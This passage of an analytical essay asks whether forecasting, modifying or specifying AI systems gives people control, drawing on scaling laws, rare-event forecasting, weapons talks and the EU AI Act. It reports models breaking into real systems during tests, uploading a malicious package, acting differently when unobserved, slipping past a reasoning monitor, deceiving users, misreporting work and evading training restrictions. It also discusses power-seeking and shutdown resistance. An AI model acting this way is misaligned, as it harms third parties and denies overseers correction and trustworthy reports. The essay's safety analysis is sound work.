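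Belrose disagreed and argued that the case holds as long as developers align the system by directly updating its internals. They can let the AI learn in many different environments and see what happens. They can also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language or return it to a previous state. Sotala added that someone who had studied a person closely for a year would not have to start again just because the person had read a newspaper.

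Byrnes agreed that one newspaper would probably do no harm, but he had years of change in mind. He compared future AI to a start-up founder, who always has to learn unfamiliar things. Belrose is right that developers could still restore such a system, but they would lose more by doing so, because everything the AI had learned since the saved copy would be gone. In the example, if the fault began on day 200, the company loses 100 days of experience, and it may be tempted to patch the current version instead.

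Rolling back an AI also restores only the AI. It doesn't return money the AI has sent, retract secrets it has published, or affect copies that other people hold. The timing condition therefore applies to retraining and rollback as it does to an off switch, and retraining is usually slower.

The strongest repair of the optimists' argument drops the claim that developers can make an AI behave well because they can change it. It says instead that developers will be able to correct most of an AI's faults, including unforeseen ones, if four things are true of that system:

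- They hold all the copies that matter, and have kept earlier versions.
- Their tests include situations that separate the behaviour they want from other behaviour that would have earned the same reward.
- Their corrections leave the evidence of misbehaviour intact.
- Faults come to light before they cause irreversible harm.

The work on emergent misalignment met these conditions fairly well, because the models were under study, the misbehaviour was blatant and none of it reached anyone who could be hurt. A system that acts on its own for long periods, or that has learned to look good to its graders, may not meet the second or fourth condition.

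The power to modify an AI can only make it behave well if someone uses that power. Byrnes considers an AI takeover likely even if controlling AI turns out to have an easy technical solution, because he expects some people not to apply it. Some will want an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, to make money or win a war. Others will think it wrong to build minds with no aspirations of their own, or will trust a safeguard that doesn't work. He thinks the rest of the world's ability to contain the resulting AIs depends on regulation and on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and he allows that reasonable people can disagree about this. But he doesn't think anyone who weighs these things carefully could put the risk as low as 1 percent.

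## Arguments from successful forecasts to control

Some optimists rely on the record of forecasting AI instead of the power to modify it. They point out that AI performance has followed smooth trends for years and that developers test each model before releasing it. Their argument also needs a linking premise:

1. AI models improve along smooth trends and pass their tests.
2. So developers can forecast how the models will behave in use.
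3. (Missing) The forecasts cover the behaviour that matters, and somebody can act on them in time.
4. So the models are under control.

A good forecast alone gives nobody control, as eclipses show, so the argument fails without step 3. Step 2 is also doubtful, because the most successful forecasts in AI are about average error.

### What scaling laws forecast

A scaling law relates a language model's average error to the resources that went into it. The error, called the loss, is low when the model gives a high probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. If N is the number of weights, the loss is roughly proportional to

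N^(−α)

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who made these laws well known in 2020, found that α was about 0.076, so using ten times as many weights reduced the loss by about 16 percent. They found similar laws for training data and computation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research programme on forecasting AI, notes that such laws apply even to models nobody has built.

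However, the loss measures how well a model predicts text, not what the model does. A model's loss falls when it gets better at predicting how a blackmailer would write, but nobody can tell from the loss whether the model will blackmail anyone. An average also hides rare events. If the error on one piece of text in a million rises from 2 to 10, the average rises by only 0.000008. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that training a model to minimise average error leaves it prone to highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

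According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of a model's average prediction error, alongside other evaluations to help set limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit defined by perplexity alone. OpenAI's suggested test for crossing the first limit is more relevant to control, because it concerns whether people can still monitor the model.

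In the early 2020s, researchers disagreed about whether smooth trends could forecast particular abilities. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have forecast it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. A test that counts only fully correct answers can make smooth improvement look sudden. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 70, 90 and then 99 percent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1 to 3, 35 and then 90 percent.

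This reply makes abilities look easier to forecast, but the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for control. An attacker who completes nine steps of a ten-step break-in doesn't get in. To forecast when a model could complete the break-in, people would have to know which steps it requires and measure the model's progress on each, and they can't get either from the average loss.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

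A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before it answers billions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed how to forecast some of these events from a small test.

For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not done so yet. They convert this into a score:

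score = −log(−log p)

They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, the points should lie roughly on a straight line. The researchers extend this line to rarer prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the straight-line trend holds, it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer would therefore have good reason to expect a failure even without having seen one.

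Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding being taken offline and copying itself elsewhere, under many sets of instructions. Where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not, their forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

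Such forecasts can help with control because they come before the failure. Developers could patch the model, or track the highest-risk prompts in live use to estimate how much longer the model can run safely. That would provide the early warning that the timing condition sometimes requires.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts would contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The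 forecast was too low for all eleven models.

If a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common ones can do well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, used the test set to forecast the worst cases in the deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. They allowed only adjustments that lowered a prompt's risk, so that the model couldn't improve the forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error fell about 60-fold, and the worst-case risk fell about as much as under training aimed directly at reducing risk. Control made the system more predictable, as it did for the chaotic population held near its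 target.

Other researchers look for rare failures instead of extrapolating to them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to identify unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and devotes more computation to them. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test.

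### Forecasting where a system will fail

People can also try to forecast which tasks a system will fail at, so they can avoid giving it those tasks. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F, each with an average success rate of 62.5 percent. A's success depends on how winding the road is, and B's on how much fog there is. The success of C and D depends on both in a fairly simple way. For E and F, no simple formula using bends and fog predicts success well.

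Suppose half of all trips are on winding roads, and A succeeds on 30 percent of those and 95 percent of the rest. An owner who declines the winding trips raises A's success rate from 62.5 to 95 percent. If F's failures are unrelated to bends or fog, declining trips because of either leaves its success rate at 62.5 percent.

The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest average error that any forecaster in a stated family can achieve. C and D are therefore less predictable to forecasters who can use only one feature of a trip than to those who can use two. The "validity envelope" is the set of conditions under which a forecaster can reliably expect a system to work well enough.

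The paper describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that tested a rule for declining tasks on four versions of GPT-3. The models had to reformat data, and a small separate program forecast each model's chance of success from features of the task and the model. The researchers rejected every task with a forecast below 1 percent. This avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost only 1.5 percent of the correct answers, so the share of correct answers rose from 55.2 percent on all tasks to 69.2 percent on the accepted ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, the rule would prevent about 206 failures and let about 242 through.

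Like Kandul and colleagues, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls predictability a prerequisite for control. Its examples better support the claim that a forecast gives people some control if they are free to decline to use the system. Being able to decline a car trip doesn't help passengers if fog comes down halfway. They then need a way to stop the car. People may also ignore useful signs. Zhou and colleagues later found that language models fail more often on questions that people consider difficult, but that people make poor use of this when deciding which answers to reject.

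### When the test differs from real use

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret on a machine in a fictional scenario. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

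Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe. As in Schwarzer and Niekum's example, the tests lacked the kind of case that caused the failure, in this case a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real.

Anthropic had already reported on three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It thought then that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. If so, clearer evidence that the targets were real should have stopped the models. For the September assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with such evidence added. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

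Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it was attacking was real but treated the attack as authorized. In reruns, it acted against the company's systems 69 percent of the time, and 67 percent when a record showed that the business had existed for years. A notice prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23 percent, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. To forecast what would stop each model, people had to know why it was attacking.

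Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake. It was right, because the exercise was simulated, so it is hard to tell what the same model would do in a real situation.

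When a model can recognise tests, forecasts based on those tests can overstate or understate how often it will fail in use. Suppose one model acts harmfully in 40 percent of situations that it classifies as tests and 1 percent of those that it classifies as real. If it recognises every test, its failure rate in testing is 40 percent. If it mistakes one real situation in twenty for a test, its failure rate in use is only about 3 percent. Suppose another model never acts harmfully in situations that it classifies as tests, but does so in 3 percent of other cases. It will pass every test that it recognises, but its failure rate in use could be about the same as the first model's.

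Current models show signs of both problems. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so what it said depended partly on who it thought was watching. Anthropic warns that future models may recognise tests and behave better during them, and researchers have already found some models doing this. More realistic tests reduce the problem, but they also need stronger barriers, since these incidents began as tests.

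The failed forecast need not have led to a loss of control. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but testers usually switch such filters off for security exercises. New monitors that block actions as they happen also caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning and actions afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

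### Using a forecast to withhold a model

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried out tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

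In this case a forecast did help with control. OpenAI used the tests to predict how the model would behave with customers, and it could withhold the model. It only needed to know that the risk was too high, not exactly how often the model would deceive people. If the forecast was too pessimistic, the company lost some time and revenue.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a developer who finds deception has seen it happen, while one who finds none still has to assume that untested situations are similar. OpenAI described an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cited offline tests and attempts to break it. These results are reasonable evidence for that comparison, but they don't show how either model would cope with an attack nobody has tried. Robustness to jailbreaks also doesn't imply good behaviour in other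 respects. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Withholding a model also does not prevent harm during training. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline got around its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A model that could do irreversible harm within an hour would have failed the timing condition for control, even if OpenAI had already decided never to release it.

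The optimistic argument is much stronger if it treats forecasts as one safeguard among several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring during training. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk, before they continue training their most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that making these as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is a challenge, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. With these safeguards, developers can keep control despite some wrong forecasts, provided that the other safeguards don't fail for the same reason.

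### Predicting that an unpredictable AI will seek power

Pessimists also make a forecast when they argue that advanced AI will seek power and resist shutdown. Yampolskiy argues that AI is unpredictable, yet he writes that "all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge" on the same instrumental goals, which are goals pursued as a means to something else.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument for this convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a chess-playing robot whose designers had taken no special precautions. He argued that it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety, because all of these would help it play more chess. Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012. His list of useful means to almost any final goal included self-preservation, keeping the same goal, becoming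 more intelligent, better technology and more resources. With its premises written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI consistently pursues some goal that depends on future events.
2. For most such goals, staying switched on and gaining resources make success more likely.
3. The AI understands this and is able to act on it.
4. Nothing else that it cares about outweighs these advantages.
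5. So it will probably seek power and resist shutdown.

A critic can object that this is inconsistent with unpredictability. If nobody can predict a superintelligence, nobody can predict that it will seek power.

The pessimist can reply that people can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it, as with the chess engine. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital, an online reference work, that extends this point to unknown goals. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables were meant to carry electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for. The passage also rejects the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

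This reply removes the contradiction, but the pessimist can no longer claim that nothing about a superintelligence is predictable. If people can predict that it will go after its off switch and the computers it runs on, they know what to protect. They may still fail to protect them, because they can't foresee its methods.

The reply also doesn't show that the prediction is true. We expect a chess engine to win because we know its goal and have seen it play, but no one has similar evidence about superintelligence. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to keep its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later, but he found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concluded that this was at best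 weak support for the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. Thorstad objects to the fourth premise, arguing that an AI with many goals may have reasons to accept shutdown.

A pessimist can answer that developers train an AI to finish long tasks rather than choosing its desires at random, and that it usually can't finish them if someone switches it off or withholds resources. This supports the prediction better than a claim about all possible minds does, but the prediction then depends on how developers train AI, which they can change.

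### Systematic and incoherent failures

The first premise is that the AI consistently pursues a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) object in *The Hot Mess of AI* that AI may often fail by acting nonsensically instead. They note that language models are not naturally optimisers and that developers have to train them to act as if they were.

To measure this, they ask a model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts:

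error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. For a pass-or-fail task with success rate p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose a model always fails 3 tasks out of 10 and always passes the other 7. Its average error is 0.3 and its incoherence is zero. Another model that passes each of the 10 tasks 70 percent of the time has the same average error, but its incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 70 percent.

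The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The models were more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Even on the same question, long attempts were more incoherent than short ones, although accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

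Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, their evidence strengthens the claim that AI is hard to predict, even at the level of outcomes, but weakens the prediction that it will seek power, so a pessimist can't use it to support both.

Their measure can't settle the matter, because incoherence is a share of the error and can rise while the systematic part stays the same or even grows. A model may also vary its methods while pursuing the same goal, as a chess engine does when it wins with different moves each time. The models they tested date from 2025, and the incidents that Anthropic investigated in newer models look more systematic. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its fictional target and attacked it. In other runs, which lasted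 between 10 and 34 hours, the models kept working on the assigned exercise, although some tried to abandon it. This is evidence of persistence, but not of a hidden goal of their own.

Random and systematic errors need different controls. If a model gives wrong answers 30 percent of the time at random, the majority of three independent attempts is wrong only about 22 percent of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts this way reduces incoherence. It does not remove a systematic error, which appears in every attempt, but once people have found such an error, they can forecast and block it. Trying again also works only if the first attempt has done no harm, so it can correct a draft answer but not a malicious package that fifteen systems have already installed.

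Commercial pressure may make AI more persistent, which would make the pessimist's first premise more plausible. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a choice between making a model more persistent and ensuring that it didn't do anything unsafe or unauthorised. A pessimist could make the narrower forecast that if developers keep rewarding persistence faster than they teach models to respect limits, models will more often exceed those limits to finish a task. Developers can test that forecast on each new model without predicting its individual actions.

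## Laws and safety rules that ask for one property to secure another

People who write rules for AI also rely on linking premises. A legislator who wants people to keep control of a machine may require its makers to predict its behaviour or write down its purpose. Whether either requirement secures control depends on the machine and on how quickly it can do harm. Governments have discussed this question for more than a decade in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

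### Predictability in the weapons talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gave the talks a useful distinction between reliability and two senses of predictability. In the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a weapon is reliable if it rarely malfunctions. It is predictable in a narrow sense if people know how it works, and in a broad sense if they know what will result from using it.

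A landmine can be reliable and predictable in the narrow sense that it always explodes when anything above a certain weight presses on it. But whoever lays it doesn't know who will step on it, or when. A chess engine is the reverse, because nobody can forecast its moves but it will almost certainly beat a weak player. A rule requiring weapons makers to explain how their products work would not protect someone walking across a minefield.

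The ICRC treats the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon as a separate part of human control. The operator needs to know what is happening, have enough time to act, and have a working link or switch. The ICRC adds that supervision generally requires knowing how the system will function, so that the operator can judge when to step in. The ICRC, like Kandul and colleagues, thus makes prediction a condition of control, although a forecast of the next few seconds may be enough. Having enough time is often the harder condition to meet. For example, air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

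In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the talks, Wallach (2016) defined a predictable weapon as one that behaves as anticipated, within the limits of its task, and produces the intended result. This definition combines a forecast with a specification, so a weapon that always hits the wrong building is easy to forecast but isn't predictable in Wallach's sense.

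Wallach argued that complex systems sometimes behave unpredictably, that nobody can afford to retest them after every software change, and that systems which keep learning can't be retested at all. He concluded that states should adopt a broad prohibition. His argument also depends on how much harm a surprise would do, and he measured risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. Suppose an autonomous machine gun has a one-in-1,000 chance of an error that kills five people, and an autonomous missile has a one-in-a-million chance of an error that kills 100,000. The missile is a thousand times less likely to err, but its expected toll is 0.1 deaths, compared with 0.005 for the gun. A rule that required only predictability would favour the missile, the type of weapon Wallach most wanted to ban.

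The ICRC currently treats prediction as necessary for control. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it says that users who can't understand, predict or explain a weapon's output can't direct the weapon at a specific military target, and that this "effectively results in a lack of control over the weapon's effects."

That step is sound if the weapon strikes before anyone can intervene, because the person who activates it has no later chance to limit what it does. It is weaker if the only problem is that nobody can explain the software. Suppose an opaque program chooses which ships to attack, but a navy activates it only in waters where every ship is an enemy warship. Every ship it could hit is then a lawful target, even though nobody knows which one it will hit or why.

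The ICRC's own remedy works in a similar way. It wants commanders to establish in advance that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes, and says they can do this only under strict limits on targets, area and duration. Suppose a civilian ship that the program could mistake for a warship enters the area about once every 200 hours. The chance that one arrives while the weapon is active is about 0.25 percent over half an hour and 21 percent over two days. The navy can make the outcome much more predictable by shortening the mission, without learning anything about the program.

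### How "control" outlasted "predictability"

Many campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that people can't meaningfully control. The phrase names the right property but sets no standard, since it could mean approving every strike, being able to cancel a strike, or only deciding where and when to launch the weapon.

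The UN's group of governmental experts (GGE) on LAWS tried to be more exact in its *Rolling text* (2025). The December draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. States should also ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Listed measures include restricting the weapon's targets, duration and area, and making sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.

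Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a bulletin on the talks, records that some participants objected to the loss of earlier wording on predictability, reliability and traceability. The draft that the chair circulated in July 2026 contained such wording. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that wording, arguing that adequate predictability helps make human control meaningful.

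According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report that the experts adopted in September affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

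The agreed safeguards still require some forecasting, although they don't use the word "predictability". In a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair explains that the safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The loss is therefore smaller than the missing word suggests, but states have less guidance on how to show that they have met the requirement.

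States also disagree about what they agreed to. Russia told the same meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the report's adoption that the references to control don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. That is a reasonable reading, but without a stated time limit or tolerance, a state could also claim control because an officer chose the launch site.

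The September text is non-binding (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). On 21 November 2026, the states in the weapons convention gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

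### Two weapons put to the text

The December 2025 draft is detailed enough to test on two hypothetical weapons. The first is a missile that circles over a small area of open sea for 20 minutes, attacks any warship radar it detects, and disarms itself if it finds none. It has no radio link, so nobody can recall it.

This missile could pass, because its users can anticipate and limit its effects if no civilian ships are in the area, and the words "and/or" allow the self-disarming mechanism to replace a recall. Without the mechanism, the missile might still be legal. Under the draft, using a weapon with unforeseeable effects "is prohibited", but states only "should" provide for deactivation.

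The second weapon is a drone that uses image-recognition software to search a town for armed vehicles. Its operator can't predict what it will select, but sees each target on a screen eight seconds before the drone fires and can cancel the attack.

If the operator needs three seconds to check the picture, two to decide and one to send the command, a cancellation takes six seconds and arrives in time. The operator could then argue that the drone's effects are limited, and can even be anticipated in one respect, because it will not fire at anything the operator rejects in time. The argument fails if the enemy jams the link, or if one person supervises 20 drones that find targets at the same moment. It also fails if the operator trusts the machine too much to reject anything, a tendency the ICRC calls automation bias.

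The ICRC's proposed ban would probably cover the drone, even with a perfect link, because users can't sufficiently predict how it will function. The missile could be allowed. This ranking makes sense because an empty sea protects civilians without anyone having to react, whereas a cancel button protects them only if somebody uses it correctly. But a drafter who wants both protections has to require both. A rule could set a maximum chance of an unlawful strike for a stated area and duration, require that a cancellation take effect before the weapon can fire, and require the weapon to disarm if it loses contact.

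### Who is responsible for a surprise

The philosopher Andreas Matthias connected predictability to responsibility in a 2004 article on what he called the responsibility gap. With its premises written out, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't, in principle, predict its future behaviour.
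3. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so he expected society to face harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

One reply is that responsibility can rest on the decision to deploy the machine. The ICRC takes this view of weapons. It says that a human always makes the decision to launch, and it counts each attack as starting when the weapon is activated, so the commander must judge then whether the attack is lawful. The December 2025 draft likewise states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

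This reply works whenever people can foresee the risk, even if they can't foresee the particular accident. Suppose a hospital's robot gives a million doses and gets one in 10,000 wrong. The hospital can expect about 100 errors, though nobody can say which patients will get the wrong dose. If it went ahead without a way to catch the errors, it can't excuse itself by saying that each one was a surprise. The first premise of Matthias's argument is too strong because it requires people to predict each action when knowing the average is enough.

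The reply is weaker when a careful operator meets a kind of failure that nobody had reason to expect, because it seems unfair to blame the operator for that. A legislature can still make the operator pay damages, much as many legal systems hold the keeper of a dangerous animal liable without proof of carelessness. Victims would then be compensated, but there would still be nobody to blame for the harm.

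Neither answer gives anyone control. Liability may encourage developers to build better safeguards, but a person can be legally responsible for a machine they can't stop.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. For civilian systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, it separately requires forecasting, a written purpose and a way to stop the system.

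Article 9 requires the system's provider to assess the risks of its intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This assessment is mainly a forecast about users, so a provider can do it well without being able to predict how the software will rank any given applicant.

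The intended purpose must be stated in both the technical documentation under Article 11 and the instructions for use under Article 13. Stating it is a much smaller task than writing a complete specification. From "Ranks applicants for warehouse jobs", a buyer can learn what the product is for, but not whether the software should mark someone down for a two-year gap in employment.

Article 14 covers control. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to detect "unexpected performance". The oversight requirement therefore applies even when a system's behaviour has been forecast well.

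But the three requirements are linked. Under Article 14, oversight aims to reduce the risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. If a provider describes the purpose poorly or overlooks a likely misuse, the overseers may have tools and training for the wrong situations. Article 9 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to consider risks that come to light once the system is on the market.

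If the ranking software has been rejecting qualified applicants for three months, a stop button can't recall the rejection letters or free the jobs that other people now have. Being able to reverse an output helps only if the employer finds the mistake before filling the jobs. A suitable test would plant a fault in a trial run and measure how long staff take to notice and correct it.

As adopted, the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its annex, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone citing the stop-button rule as binding on a particular system therefore needs to check the amended timetable. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers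 of general-purpose models since August 2025, but neither includes the stop-button rule.

### Controllability as a condition of development

Some proposals would apply before a system exists. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

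This wording requires controllability, but it doesn't require anyone to predict a superintelligence's actions or write down human values. It leaves open how much control is enough. A signatory who demands a guarantee may think the condition can never be met, and so the prohibition can never end, while one who accepts a very small chance of failure may disagree.

A survey of researchers could show whether there is a consensus, but the researchers would need evidence for their views. They could look for trials in which people stopped capable systems that were trying to avoid being stopped, with time limits and acceptable failure rates set in advance. While the prohibition holds, these trials can involve only systems weaker than those it covers.

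The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, has not become law. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The ban on traits restricts what systems are or can do, so it would protect human control only if the listed traits are the ones that lead to losing that control.

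To comply with such a ban, a developer would have to show that a system lacks the traits, which is hard because better prompts or tools may later bring out an ability that the tests missed. The ban could also cover a system that people can stop, and miss a simple trading program that ruins a firm before its staff can react. Its supporters may accept covering too many systems as a safety margin, but dangerous systems that lack the traits need a different rule.

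Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal, the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

These are mainly requirements for corrigibility, despite the word "control", because they concern how the model responds when someone tries to stop it. Good evidence would come from trials that give the model a strong reason to continue and no sign that it is being tested. If a model accepts shutdown in all of 3,000 independent trials, its true failure rate in situations of that kind is probably below one in 1,000. The trials wouldn't show that staff will notice a problem in time to order the shutdown. Microsoft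 would also need a way to cut off a model that refuses, and to test it separately.

### Tests for each requirement

| Requirement | Property asked for | Suitable test | What passing leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon's effects can be anticipated and limited (December 2025 draft) | Outcome-level predictability, with limits on use | Trials in realistic, varied conditions, giving a rate of unlawful strikes for a stated area and duration | That anyone can cancel a strike |
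| People can deactivate a weapon in time, and/or it disables itself (same draft) | Controllability | Timed cancellations with real operators, including with a jammed link | That an operator will recognise a bad target |
| Providers assess foreseeable misuse (AI Act, Article 9) | Predictability of users | Trials with typical users, compared with later incident records | That the system behaves well when people use it properly |
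| Providers document the intended purpose (Articles 11 and 13) | Partial specification | Independent readers apply the text to disputed cases and compare verdicts | That the system does what the text describes |
| Overseers can interrupt the system (Article 14) | Controllability | Unannounced drills with planted faults | That anyone can reverse the harm already done |
| Scientists agree that superintelligence will be controllable (2025 statement) | Controllability, as experts judge it | A survey, backed by trials against systems that resist | That results from weaker systems carry over |
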